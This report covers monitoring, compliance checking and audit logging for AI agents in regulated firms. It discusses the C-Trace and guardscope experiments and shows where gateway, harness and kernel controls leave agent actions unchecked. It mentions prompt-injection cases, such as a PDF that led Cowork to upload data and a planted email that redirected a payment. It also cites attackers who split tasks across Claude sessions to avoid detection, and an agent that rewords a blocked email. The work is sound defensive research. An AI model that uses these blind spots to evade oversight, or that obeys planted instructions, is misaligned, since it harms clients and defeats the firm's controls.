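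Cribl sells software for routing logs, and its *Stop guessing what your AI did* (2026) recommends giving the telemetry and compliance records the same field names for user, tool, file, approval and time before they reach the SIEM. An analyst could then write a rule to detect a query to the client database followed by an email to an outside address. The rule would still need the client's record to tell proper recipients from wrong ones. The approval event is also useful evidence, because if the email went out under a standing permission, the assistant may never have seen the address.

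Some sessions need different rules. In Claude Science, calls to connected tools appear inside a block of code, so a search for the mail tool's name among the tool calls finds nothing. Scheduled Cowork tasks in the cloud belong to an agent, and the person who started them is recorded in a separate field, so a search for cloud sessions by the assistant's user ID misses them.

A DLP scanner can look for the firm's real account numbers in the same transcript. By default, Anthropic cuts each tool input and each text result at 10,000 bytes, so the scanner has to request more text to see all of a longer client list. The firm can raise the limit to about one megabyte. PDFs and images appear only as placeholders, so the scanner cannot read a scanned passport.

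Even a perfect match would come after the email was sent. Anthropic introduced inference hooks in beta on 5 August to allow a check beforehand. The hooks hold each prompt until a server the customer chooses allows or denies it. Like other prompt-layer controls, they would probably not block the client review.

The third destination is a communications archive. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists Global Relay, which archives Claude conversations, files and projects, and Hadrius, which adds automated surveillance for brokers and advisers. Neither description mentions Cowork or Claude Code sessions by name, though some other vendors' entries do. A broker should ask whether its archive retrieves session transcripts as well as chats, particularly where US record-keeping rules apply.

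The archive also has to collect cloud sessions promptly, because once a user deletes one, the Compliance API no longer returns it and Anthropic cannot recover it. An employee who used the web version to take client data could delete the session before a nightly export captured it.

An investigator can use the archived transcript to test the three explanations for the private address, but should read it carefully. Project instruction files appear as ordinary user messages, so a line that the assistant added weeks ago, or that a colleague added to a shared file, would look as if the assistant had typed it that day. If an outsider planted the instruction in a PDF, the investigator might see only a placeholder. MintMCP cites a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor in which instructions in a PDF led Cowork to upload sensitive data to an outside server.

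OpenAI offers a similar feed through a compliance API for ChatGPT Enterprise, introduced in July 2024 with time-stamped records of conversations and uploaded files, and connections to archive and DLP products. Like Anthropic's feed, it initially covered chat. A firm that uses agents from either supplier can check whether the feed covers them by running a harmless task through every permitted route and looking for the task's tool calls in the feed.

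### Transcripts and employee privacy

A system that records everything an agent reads creates a new store of sensitive data. Anthropic does not mask web addresses, passwords or personal data in the transcripts. In the client review, the client's holdings were in one database before the session, but afterwards they may also be in Anthropic's transcript, the SIEM, the DLP product and the archive. An intruder who stole an access key with permission to read user content could retrieve transcripts from every organisation the key covers.

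Staff have reason to object as well. An employee who asks Claude to help reword a request for sick leave has disclosed a health matter to whoever reads the transcripts. The transcripts also include drafts and abandoned questions that an employee would not expect a compliance officer to see. Even when the firm has turned content off, Cowork's telemetry includes the user's email address and the paths of connected folders, so the metadata could link an employee to a folder called "Grievance against manager".

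The UK Information Commissioner's Office published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. An employer needs a lawful basis and a clear purpose, must tell workers what it monitors and why, and should choose the least intrusive means that will achieve its purpose. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for workers, the employer must first carry out a data-protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them. Workers can request copies of the personal data the employer has collected about them.

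In a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the EU's data-protection authorities recommended that employees know the rules DLP software uses to flag an email, and that the software warn the sender before transmission so that the sender can cancel. An agent's approval prompt could give the same warning if it showed the assistant the recipient's address. This would intrude less than searching the transcript later, and it might stop the leak.

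A firm can reduce the intrusion by starting with metadata and opening a transcript only after an alert. Anthropic's session list allows this because it shows the user, product and times without any conversation. But metadata alone would not catch the client review. With content turned off, the telemetry omits the mail tool's arguments, so the firm cannot tell the client's mailbox from the assistant's. As a compromise, software can scan the full transcript for account numbers and outside recipients and show a reviewer only the matching passages. The firm still has to justify collecting everything, but far fewer people read it.

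Access controls can narrow this further. The firm can limit a key to one organisation, keep it away from line managers, and record each time a reviewer opens a transcript. Cribl's software can mask chosen fields before they reach the SIEM, but masking the recipient's address would remove the detail that the client-review alert depends on.

Limited retention is harder to arrange. An Enterprise customer can shorten Anthropic's default period to as little as 30 days, but the setting applies to the whole organisation, so a broker cannot choose six years for its traders and 30 days for its canteen staff. In Anthropic's course, Pluto sets a short period for everyone, and its reviewer copies whatever the company must keep into a separate archive before Anthropic deletes it. This protects employees only if the reviewer copies selectively and the archive also has a deletion date.

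## The C-Trace experiment: checking a whole session instead of single messages

A firm that saves full session traces still has to find the breaches in them. Some breaches depend on what happened earlier in the session. A marketing email, for example, is a breach if the customer never agreed to receive one. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) introduces and tests C-Trace, a monitor that checks each step an agent takes against the record of the session so far. Its rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. One of the four agents in the test opens accounts at a bank.

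### A session as labelled events

C-Trace stores a session trace as a sequence of events, e₁ to eₙ. An event can be a user message, an assistant message, a tool call, a tool result, a consent or an erasure request. The monitor gives each event two labels. The data label lists the categories of personal data in the event, such as an email address or date of birth, and the purpose label lists what the event is for, such as support or marketing.

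The data label comes from a program that searches messages and tool arguments for known patterns. The purpose label comes mainly from a policy that the firm writes in advance. For the online shop in the test, the policy declares three purposes (support, sales and marketing), assigns each tool to one of them, and lists the data each purpose needs. Support can use an email address and an order number, but marketing can use only the email address. If the user's request names another purpose, the monitor adds it to the label.

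Only the firm's application can create a consent event, for example when a customer ticks an opt-in box. The monitor never infers consent from what a customer writes in the chat.

### The four rules

In slightly simplified notation, C(e) stands for the data categories in event e, and Π(e) for its purposes.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P₁, consent | ∀i, ∀p ∈ Π(eᵢ): C(eᵢ) ≠ ∅ and p ∉ L ⇒ ∃j < i: eⱼ = Consent(p) | If an event carries personal data for some purpose, an earlier event must record consent to that purpose. L is the list of purposes that need no consent. |
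| P₂, purpose limitation | ∀i: Π(eᵢ) ⊆ D | Every purpose must be in D, the list the firm has declared. |
| P₃, data minimisation | ∀i: eᵢ is a tool call ⇒ C(eᵢ) ⊆ N(eᵢ) | A tool call may carry only the data in N(eᵢ), which at least one of its purposes needs. |
| P₄, erasure | ∀i, ∀j > i: eᵢ = Erasure(s) ⇒ eⱼ does not disclose s | After an erasure request for person s, no later event may reveal an identifier of that person. |

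Kahani and colleagues present all four as rules about the history of a session, but only consent and erasure refer to earlier events. The other two compare a single event with the firm's policy, so a filter that checks one call at a time could enforce them if it had that policy and the purpose labels.

The consent rule is also looser than a firm would want. It accepts any earlier consent to the purpose, without checking who gave it or whether they have since withdrawn it. This matters little in a shop's chat with one customer, but in a brokerage session that covers several clients, one client's consent to marketing would count for all of them. The underlying logic can express stricter rules. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote one under which consent lasts 24 hours. It allows an export 12 hours after consent and flags the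 same export 48 hours after. They also propose tying each approval of a payment to the exact payee and amount.

The erasure rule has the opposite problem, because a broker has to keep many client records even if the client asks for them to be erased. Kahani and colleagues note that a firm can add exceptions for legal obligations, audits and fraud prevention.

### A marketing email, event by event

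In the paper's running example, the shop's agent has just refunded an order when the customer asks for marketing emails.

- e₃: The customer's message contains an email address. The data label is "email", and there is no purpose label.
- e₄: The agent calls the customer-lookup tool with the address and an order number. The purpose is support, which the policy exempts from consent. Support needs both items, so the call passes.
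- e₇: After the refund, the agent acknowledges it in a message without personal data.
- e₈: The customer writes that they consented to marketing yesterday and asks the agent to sign them up. C-Trace records this as a user message and nothing more.
- e₉: The agent calls the marketing-email tool. The labels are "email" and "marketing".

The monitor searches e₁ to e₈ for consent to marketing and finds none, so it blocks e₉ before the tool runs. It logs ⟨P₁, 9, email, block⟩, which gives the rule, event number, data category and decision.

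The customer may have been telling the truth. If they opted in on the website yesterday, the firm has to load that consent into today's session, or the monitor will block a legitimate email.

C-Trace keeps two versions of the trace. The accepted trace leaves out blocked events, so later checks do not treat the marketing email as something that happened. The audit trace keeps everything, including failed attempts, and is the version a compliance reviewer would read. For some breaches, the monitor can also redact the offending data. For example, it can remove an unnecessary date of birth from a refund call and check the call again.

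Blocking works for these rules because a breach is final as soon as it occurs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) also includes rules in which one event requires a later one. A broker's agent that opens an account might, for example, have to send the client a disclosure afterwards. The agent may still comply until the session ends, so there is no single call to block, and the monitor can report the omission only at the end.

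### The test

Kahani and colleagues adapted the online shop agent, an airline customer-service agent and a medical-records assistant from published examples, and wrote the bank agent themselves. All four ran on gpt-4o-mini, an older, small OpenAI model. The researchers set it up not to refuse requests, so that the model's own refusals would not be counted as C-Trace's successes.

Each agent faced 400 attack conversations, 100 aimed at each rule. In half of them, software had reworded a few basic requests, for instance by adding urgency or false authority. The other half opened with a prompt from a public collection of attacks and then named the tool the agent should use. Each agent also faced 100 harmless conversations. Half were ordinary support requests, and half looked suspicious but broke no rule, such as when a customer volunteered an address.

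The experiment compared C-Trace with two filters that have no memory of the session, and with having no monitor. The keyword filter blocked any tool call that carried payment details, a date of birth, a government ID or health data. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for detecting personal data, scanned tool calls and replies for actual values, such as a card or passport number.

The difference is clearest in the results for the bank agent. The first four columns of figures give the number of attacks, out of 100, that ended in a violation, and the last gives the number of harmless conversations blocked, out of 100.

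| Check | No consent | Undeclared purpose | Unneeded data | Disclosure after erasure | Harmless, but blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 58 | 42 | 48 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 100 | 23 | 0 | 48 | 99 |
| Presidio | 100 | 57 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| C-Trace, perfect labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Presidio missed all 100 consent violations at the bank and 311 of the 318 across the four agents. A marketing email may contain nothing more sensitive than an address, and Presidio has no record of whether the customer opted in. The keyword filter also missed all 100 violations at the bank, and it blocked 99 of 100 harmless conversations there because opening a bank account requires a date of birth and an ID. It blocked no harmless conversations at the shop or the airline, where support requests rarely need such data.

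The keyword filter stopped every case of unneeded data at all four agents. Presidio stopped all 42 cases at the bank but let through 46 of 85 at the medical agent. A simple filter can be enough when a single call shows the whole problem and the firm's legitimate work doesn't involve the same data.

The comparison still favors session history somewhat. C-Trace had the firm's policy as well as the history, and the filters had neither, so their poor results on undeclared purposes may come from the missing policy. The harmless conversations at the shop were also all support requests, and the paper describes none in which a customer opted in to marketing and then received an email. A rule that blocked every marketing email would therefore have matched C-Trace's score on consent at the shop. A fairer test would include many customers with valid consent and count how many got their emails.

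The violation rates do not measure how often agents break rules in normal work, because the model was compliant and the users were hostile. In the ordinary customer-service simulations that *LEANGUARD* uses, a judging model found policy violations in 9.7 per cent of conversations without a guard.

### Why C-Trace scored zero

C-Trace's perfect score follows from the design. After each attack, a separate program searched the accepted trace for the forbidden behaviour, which for consent meant a marketing call with no earlier consent event. The consent rule removes exactly those calls from the accepted trace, so if the labels are correct, the program has none to find. Kahani and colleagues write that the zero result holds by construction and is not a guarantee for real deployments.

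The score is still some evidence that the code works. The authors also wrote the policy in two other languages, one of them for outside auditors, who can run it on a stored trace with standard software. They compared the working monitor with the auditors' version on 720 generated traces and with the other version on 400, and found no disagreement. The auditors' version may be as useful to a regulated firm as the blocking, since an examiner could use it to check the monitor's verdicts without trusting the firm's own program.

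These results don't test whether the rules capture the law. As an independent check, the authors gave gpt-4o-mini the text of the GDPR articles and had it judge 251 of the violations. Its verdicts matched their program's in 88 per cent of cases overall, but in only 71 per cent of the consent cases. The authors attribute the gap to ambiguity about when a message through a support channel needs consent. They also wrote the policies for all four agents, whereas a bank would have to write its own. An error in that policy, such as assigning a tool to the wrong purpose, would consistently produce wrong verdicts.

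The agents never worked with real customers or had to react to a blocked call. Kahani and colleagues ran each conversation through the model once and replayed the same output through every monitor. This makes the comparison fair, but a live agent might respond to a block by trying another tool. For example, the shop's agent has a tool for customer-service notifications, which the policy assigns to support. A promotion sent with that tool would need no consent unless the customer's request had mentioned marketing.

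### When the labels are wrong

The experiment also tested imperfect labels by making the monitor miss data categories at random and, in a separate run, add categories that were not there. The table gives the range across the four agents, in per cent. The first four columns of figures show the share of actual violations that C-Trace missed when labels were missing. The last shows the share of harmless conversations it flagged when false labels were added.

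| Label error | No consent | Undeclared purpose | Unneeded data | Disclosure after erasure | Harmless, but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–10 | 0 | 2–3 | 0–12 | 0–16 |
| 25% | 12–28 | 0 | 8–24 | 12–33 | 0–24 |
| 50% | 37–53 | 0 | 20–45 | 16–60 | 0–54 |

The consent column follows the error rate fairly closely because the consent rule applies only to events that carry personal data. In a marketing call, the email address may be the only such data, and if the monitor misses it, the call appears to need no consent. The purpose rule is unaffected because it uses only the purpose label. The authors left that label intact, but in practice it could be wrong too.

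The 10 per cent error rate that Kahani and colleagues call realistic may be optimistic. The monitor in *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025), which uses Presidio to label data, found 75 per cent of the personal data in one set of 100 test prompts and 52 per cent in a harder set of 100 samples. By that measure, the lower two rows of the table are closer to what a firm should expect. But tool arguments may be easier to label than free text, since a field name such as "email" indicates what the field contains.

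The random errors are also less harmful than real ones. A recogniser that isn't set up for the format of one country's ID numbers will miss them every time, and every client from that country will lose the protection. The authors acknowledge that their test does not reproduce such failures. They advise firms to test the labelling on their own data and to consider blocking when the monitor's result is uncertain for high-risk categories. Blocking in those cases would reduce missed violations but add false alarms, which somebody has to review.

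Checking the rules takes a median of only 1.8 microseconds per event, so a firm could use a slower but better labeller.

AudAgent, the monitor that Zheng and colleagues built, avoids much of the work of writing a policy. Four language models each read the AI provider's published privacy policy and convert it into a list of data types, with conditions for collecting, using, sharing and keeping them. AudAgent includes a data type only if at least three of the models extracted it. It then runs on the user's computer, follows the data through the session and can block a transfer. In one test, a user asked an agent to complete a friend's contact details. When the agent tried to send the friend's personal email address to an outside search tool, AudAgent flagged the attempt as a violation of a rule the user had added.

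The automatic conversion loses detail because AudAgent reduces every purpose to "relevant" or "irrelevant" to the task. Unlike C-Trace, it could not separate support from marketing. An agent can also comply fully with a weak privacy policy. None of the four providers' policies that Zheng and colleagues examined explicitly protected US social security numbers, and AudAgent needed an extra built-in rule to block them. A bank would probably have to write its own policy anyway, because its duties to clients go well beyond an AI provider's privacy notice.

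### Whether the record contains the approval

C-Trace's consent rule works only if something in the session creates consent events. Kekatos and colleagues tested similar rules on sessions that other researchers had recorded, and many of these contained no such events. Their general rules required an earlier approval before an agent transferred money, sent data out, deleted something or changed a setting. In 6,899 recorded runs of banking, travel and office tasks, they found no approvals, because the user gave one instruction at the start and had no later turn in which to approve anything.

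Without approvals, the rules flagged every action of a risky type. They caught 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks but also flagged 29.3 per cent of the harmless runs, and 79.2 per cent of the harmless runs in banking. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a simple list of risky verbs would have given the same verdicts. Many office agents work like the recorded ones, taking a long series of actions after a single request. Before a firm can check approvals, it has to design a step at which someone gives them.

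Even when users approve a change, they may do so only in chat. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 recorded customer-service conversations in which the agent had to confirm changes with the customer. In 52.5 per cent of them, the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything, but always in an ordinary message, which C-Trace would not count as consent. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), by contrast, a language model reads the whole session before the agent answers. It accepts consent given in the user's messages, but accepts facts only if a tool result confirms them.

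This approach would let a customer agree to marketing by typing "yes, please". But the model would also have to recognise that "I already consented yesterday" is a claim about the past, and it might get that wrong. C-Trace cannot make this mistake, although it also blocks customers who really have agreed in the chat. For anything a regulator might later examine, C-Trace's stricter approach seems better, and a firm can block fewer of these customers by showing a confirmation button that creates the event.

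A monitor for Claude Cowork would have to read the telemetry as well as the session transcripts to find approvals. Kekatos and colleagues recommend twelve fields for each event, including the time, the actor, the recipient, an approval number, a session number and the state of the affected record before and after. They argue that these fields take little effort to save, because the harness has them all at the moment of the call.

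### The client review under these rules

C-Trace's four rules would probably not stop the brokerage's agent from emailing the client review to a private address, because none of them covers the recipient. Preparing reviews is a declared purpose, a review needs the client's name, account number and holdings, and nobody has asked for erasure. If the firm prepares reviews under its contract with the client, it would also have exempted that purpose from the consent rule. The monitor would detect no violation even with the whole session available.

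Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that come closer. They compare two recorded banking sessions with the same three calls: read the inbox, get past transactions, send money. In the harmless session, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice and the money goes to an account that appears among the past transactions. In the attacked one, an email contains a planted instruction and the money goes to an account that no lookup returned. The final calls look alike, and only the earlier results separate them. A matching rule for email, in the notation used above, would be:

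∀i: eᵢ sends an email to r ⇒ ∃j < i: eⱼ is a lookup result that lists r as a contact

Compared with flagging every transfer, the rule for payments reduced false alarms in harmless banking runs from 44 to 24 per cent, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but in a larger set of 700, from several models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. The rule for email recipients reduced false alarms less, from 15.2 to 10.9 per cent, and caught only 39.2 per cent of the attacks.

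At the brokerage, the email rule would flag an address that the agent found in an old thread. It would miss the same address if the staff directory listed it, so the monitor would need the client's own record as well as the trace.

Other breaches also depend on facts that no message contains. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to read a document meant for partners, then read an internal financial report, and then email a combined summary to an outside partner. Reading each document is proper, but the email is a breach because of what the agent has already read in the session and who receives the summary.

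Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, ran 120 such cases, half of them harmless, with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Although the users acted in good faith, 90 to 98 per cent of the risky cases ended in a violation, depending on the model. A check of visible content for words such as "salary" and for sums of money caught 122 of the 304 violations. A check with access to the organisation's records and the session's history caught 267, and each check wrongly blocked five harmless runs.

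These figures are stronger evidence for using context than for using history alone, because many of the violations depended on facts such as who was allowed to see a document or whether a contact had left. Wu and Gong also designed the cases to hide those facts from the content check, and they state that this check does not represent a commercial DLP product. The check that performed better had complete and correct records, which few firms have.

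It also treats every document the agent has read in the session as part of every later email. An agent that opened an internal report in the morning could not then email an outside client about lunch. In long sessions, this would block more and more ordinary work unless the firm started a new session for each task.

### When the work spans many sessions

Starting a new session for each task has its own drawback, because a breach can be spread over several sessions. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reports that a group it identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The attackers posed as employees of legitimate security firms. They split the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, gave the tasks to separate instances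 of Claude, and used their own software to combine the results across sessions.

A monitor that read one of those sessions from beginning to end might have found only routine security work. According to Anthropic, the activity was eventually detected because it was sustained.

The same problem can arise in a regulated firm without a skilled attacker. An assistant at the brokerage could have the agent send one client review a day to an outside address, each in its own session. After a year the assistant would have several hundred clients' details, although no session involved more than one client. To detect this, the firm would have to combine months of session records by user and recipient.

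## The guardscope experiment: which agent actions a control can check

A firm can find an action in its session records only if the action was recorded there. Similarly, C-Trace can block a marketing email only if the harness passes the call to it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) measured how many of an agent's actions pass through a control. Bhuvaneswari works at Standard Chartered, an international bank. The paper's software, also called guardscope, makes an agent harness carry out a fixed set of actions, collects the control's records of them, and compares these with the operating system's record of what happened.

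Gateways show why the comparison matters. A gateway is a server that an agent's tool calls pass through so that the firm can check and record them. It receives the full text of each call. But the harness can also start a tool as a program on the same machine and exchange messages with it there, and a script that the agent runs can open its own network connection. Unless the firm also routes that traffic through the gateway, the gateway's log won't include it, and a clean log will show only that the recorded calls were harmless.

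### Fifteen paths from the model to an effect

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which a model's output can lead to an action. The table sorts them into five families and gives an ordinary example of each from the brokerage.

| Family | Paths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to tool servers | 4 | The agent queries the client database through MCP |
| Work inside the harness | 3 | A built-in function saves the client review to disk |
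| Programs that the harness starts or schedules | 3 | A script converts the review to a PDF |
| Other network connections | 2 | A script fetches share prices from a website |
| Delegation and other messages | 3 | The agent hands the charts to a second agent |

A control may check one path in a family and miss another. For example, when the harness runs a script, a check at that moment covers what the script does until it finishes. If the script leaves a program running, no check inside the harness covers what that program does later.

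The researchers compiled the list from the routes that real harnesses use, and two AI models proposed and reviewed candidates. This method does not guarantee a complete list. Some of the boundaries are also debatable. For example, the paper says that checks inside the harness miss files that a built-in function, such as the file tools in Claude Code, reads or writes directly. But a harness that asks permission before running such a tool does check the request, even if it does not check the file operation that follows.

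### Where a firm can place a control

The most common placement is a gateway between the harness and its tool servers. A basic gateway carries only calls that travel over the network. A firm can strengthen this setup by blocking all other outgoing traffic by default. It can go further by also sending calls to tool servers on the agent's own machine through the gateway.

A control can also sit inside the harness and check each tool call before the harness runs it. It may be a permission prompt or a policy engine, which is a program that applies written rules to the call.

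The remaining placement is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, so a control there can observe almost everything the agent does on that machine.

The table gives the coverage Toyoda and colleagues derived for each placement. A path counts as blocked if something other than the control's policy stops it, which here means the network filter.

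| Placement | Paths checked | Paths blocked | Depends on set-up | What the control can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for networked tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | Full content of tool calls |
| Same gateway, other outgoing traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | Full content of tool calls |
| Gateway for all tool servers, other outgoing traffic blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | Full content of tool calls |
| Permission checks in the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | Tool name, arguments, session so far |
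| Permission checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | All of the above |
| Policy engine in the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | File names, network addresses, which program started which |

Delegation is one of the paths where coverage depends on the set-up. If the brokerage's agent passes work to a second agent, the harness checks the second agent's actions only when that agent runs under the same rules.

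Kernel controls have the widest coverage, but their records are the least informative. In the client review, a harness check can read the recipient's address. A kernel control can record that a program opened the review and connected to the mail server, but it can't distinguish an email to the client from one to the assistant, because both go to the same server. It also records programs unrelated to the agent, and somebody has to filter those out.

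Permission checks in the harness have access to the session so far, which gives some indication of an action's purpose. The harness is therefore the most natural place for rules about earlier consent, such as C-Trace's.

Toyoda and colleagues also classified several dozen products and research systems, mostly from source code and documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and hardly any systems worked in the kernel. A firm that buys a typical product will therefore get detailed records of a few paths.

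### Replaying 15 actions

Guardscope first examines a control's source code and predicts which paths it can check. It then tests the control in four steps:

1. It sets up the harness, the control and a separate kernel sensor, which the control cannot alter.
2. It sends one action that the control's policy must refuse, and continues only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal. Without this step, a control that had not finished starting up would look like one with poor coverage.
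3. It replays 15 fixed actions through the harness. A script supplies the requests in place of a live model, so every run contains the same actions.
4. It compares the control's records with the sensor's. If the control reports that it refused an action, guardscope confirms that the kernel shows no sign of the action taking effect.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, some to networked servers and some to local ones. The other eight wrote files, started programs, read credentials or opened network connections without a tool call that the control could check. The researchers ran every placement with a harness called Pi. The gateway was part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and the kernel control was ActPlane, a research system.

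| Control | The 7 tool calls | The 8 other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for networked tool servers | Checked the networked calls | Checked none |
| Same gateway, other outgoing traffic blocked | Checked the networked calls | Checked none; the filter blocked 2 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, other outgoing traffic blocked | Checked all 7 | Checked none; the filter blocked 2 |
| Checks in the harness, with or without a gateway | Checked all 7 | Checked none |
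| ActPlane in the kernel | Checked none | Checked 7 |

With harness checks and a gateway together, eight of the 15 actions took effect without any policy evaluation. ActPlane also missed eight, mostly different ones: all seven tool calls and one outgoing network message.

ActPlane's result is far below the 13 paths that the kernel placement could cover in principle. A kernel control handles only the events its developers have connected it to, and ActPlane had no connection for the tool calls and a documented gap for that kind of network message. A firm that is offered "kernel-level monitoring" should therefore ask the supplier which events the product covers. ActPlane was also hard to install, and loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

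Toyoda and colleagues chose the mix of actions, so eight out of 15 does not estimate how much agent activity goes unchecked in a real firm. An office agent that works almost entirely through networked tools might send nearly everything through a gateway, while a coding agent that runs scripts all day might send very little. The 15 actions also used only four of the 15 paths. The results for the other 11 come from the researchers' analysis of the designs, not from tests. They repeated the basic gateway test with a second harness, OpenClaw, and got the same counts, which suggests that the gateway's placement explains the result better than any peculiarity of Pi.

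Guardscope counts an action as checked if it passed through the control, whatever the control then decided. If a gateway examined the email to the assistant's private address and allowed it, guardscope would count that email as checked. The experiment didn't include hostile users or measure how often the controls made the right decision. ActPlane refused only one action, stopping a program as it started.

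### Which controls to combine

Adding a gateway to the harness checks left the same eight actions unchecked, because both controls examine tool calls. The gateway does record each request as it left the harness, so an investigator can compare it with the harness's log. But five of the 15 paths, including scheduled jobs and programs that keep running after a tool call ends, pass through neither control, so a second gateway or a stricter permission prompt would not catch them.

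Toyoda and colleagues slightly overstate their own analysis when they conclude that combining controls below the kernel adds no coverage. According to that analysis, a gateway can in some set-ups check two paths that harness checks miss: a tool call made from inside another tool, and an MCP request that isn't a tool call. Combining the two controls should therefore cover both paths in those set-ups, although the paper's results table lists them as unchecked for the combination. The network filter also stopped two actions that no harness check examined, but it did so by blocking traffic, not by judging each action.

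The researchers recommend combining controls at different layers, such as harness checks and kernel monitoring. They did not run such a combination, but their counts suggest it would cover 14 of the 15 actions. The harness checks covered the seven tool calls, and ActPlane covered seven of the other eight actions. The remaining action was an outgoing network message, which the filter blocked in the gateway runs.

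At the brokerage, harness checks would compare the recipient of each email with the client's record. Blocking other outgoing traffic would force messages through the firm's own mail system, where DLP software can read them. Kernel monitoring would record files and programs that the tool calls do not account for. The firm would then have to match these records with each other, which takes some work because a kernel record has no session number. Guardscope matched some events by their target, such as a file or address that the test had fixed in advance. In normal work, an analyst would have to rely on times and on which program started which. Giving the agent its own virtual machine would remove many of the unrelated programs from the record.

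A kernel control has to run on the same machine as the agent, so a firm usually can't install one for an agent that runs on a supplier's servers. The firm then depends on the supplier's controls and records, but it can ask the supplier for a coverage test. Toyoda and colleagues released guardscope partly so that developers could publish the results of such tests. For agents on its own machines, the firm can run the test itself and repeat it after each update, as it would repeat the planted-email test that would have exposed the Copilot fault.

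### What a useful record contains

An action that passes through a control can still leave a record with too little detail to use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor needs to establish from the record: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

They measure the record of actions in two ways:

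action coverage = relevant actions in the record ÷ all relevant actions

record fidelity = average share of the necessary fields that the record keeps for each action it contains

Suppose the relevant actions in the client review are the database query, the file and the email, and that an auditor needs five fields for each: the user, the tool, the time, the arguments and the result. A log that records all three actions, but only the tool and the time for each, has 100 per cent coverage and 40 per cent fidelity. Like Claude Cowork's default telemetry, it shows that the agent sent an email but not to whom.

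A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the brokerage requires staff to approve every email to an outside address, but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied, no matter what else the log contains. Nian and colleagues call such a case undecidable and treat it separately from a violation. Without this distinction, a compliance department would have to count every gap in the log as either a breach or a pass.

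Context matters because the same final action can have different histories. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email. The agent changes the text, tries again and gets human approval. A log of only the sent email would omit the first attempt, so an auditor could not tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or worked around a rule.

Several parties often share responsibility for an action. A user may instruct an agent, which passes the task to a second agent, which calls an outside service. If the log names only the last of these, an investigator cannot trace the action back to whoever started it. The software that Nian and colleagues tested has this weakness because it records the immediate caller and the session but not the whole chain.

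That software, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs and records the arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the one to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. The short delay suggests that speed is no reason to avoid detailed logging. The evidence about security is weaker, because members of the same research group built Aegis and the attack set was small. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not fully audited a working system.

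### Showing that nobody has changed the log

An employee who has misused an agent may want to edit the log, and so may a supplier whose product has failed. Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection on four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the system only adds entries, and nobody can delete or reorder them.
- Level 2: a chain of hashes links the entries, so a later change breaks the chain.
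- Level 3: the system also signs the entries digitally, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

Almost any change to a piece of data gives it a different hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' tool calls, gives a typical design for the chain. In simplified notation, the hash of entry i is:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, rᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, i is the entry's number and rᵢ is its content. Suppose entry 40 records the email to the private address, and someone changes the recipient. The stored hash of entry 40 no longer matches its content. If the person recalculates that hash, the stored hash of entry 41 no longer matches, because it was calculated from the old hash of entry 40. A program that recalculates the chain from the beginning will detect the first mismatch, as well as a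 missing number if someone deletes an entry.

Someone who controls the whole log could still rewrite every entry from 40 onwards. The defence is to regularly copy the latest hash somewhere that person can't change it, such as in locked storage or with an outside party. The rewritten chain then won't match the saved hash. *Mandato* (2026) describes a variant that combines a batch of entries into one hash and gets a trusted timestamp for it. The methods are much older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces chained hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

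A log has to be protected from the time the system writes it. Signing a year-old log today shows only that nobody changes it after today, as Nian and colleagues point out, and someone may already have altered it.

A firm can design a log that nobody can change and still respect a client's right to have data erased. *aiAuthZ* stores sensitive content in encrypted form and builds the chain from hashes of that content. When the retention period ends, the system deletes the encrypted text and leaves the hashes. The firm can still verify the chain and see from the log what was decided. For some sensitive values, *Mandato* stores only a code derived from the value, and someone who holds the original can later prove that it matches. A broker would have to use either method with care, because an investigator of the client review would need the recipient's address.

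*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case in which a firm doesn't trust the company hosting its agent. The paper presents Omega, a system that runs agents inside a protected area of the processor that the host cannot read. Software outside the agents' reach logs their tool calls and the policy decisions, and the hardware supplies evidence that a genuine copy of Omega produced the log. Omega is a research prototype, and the tested version lacked one of the isolation layers in the design.

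### Finding what the log left out

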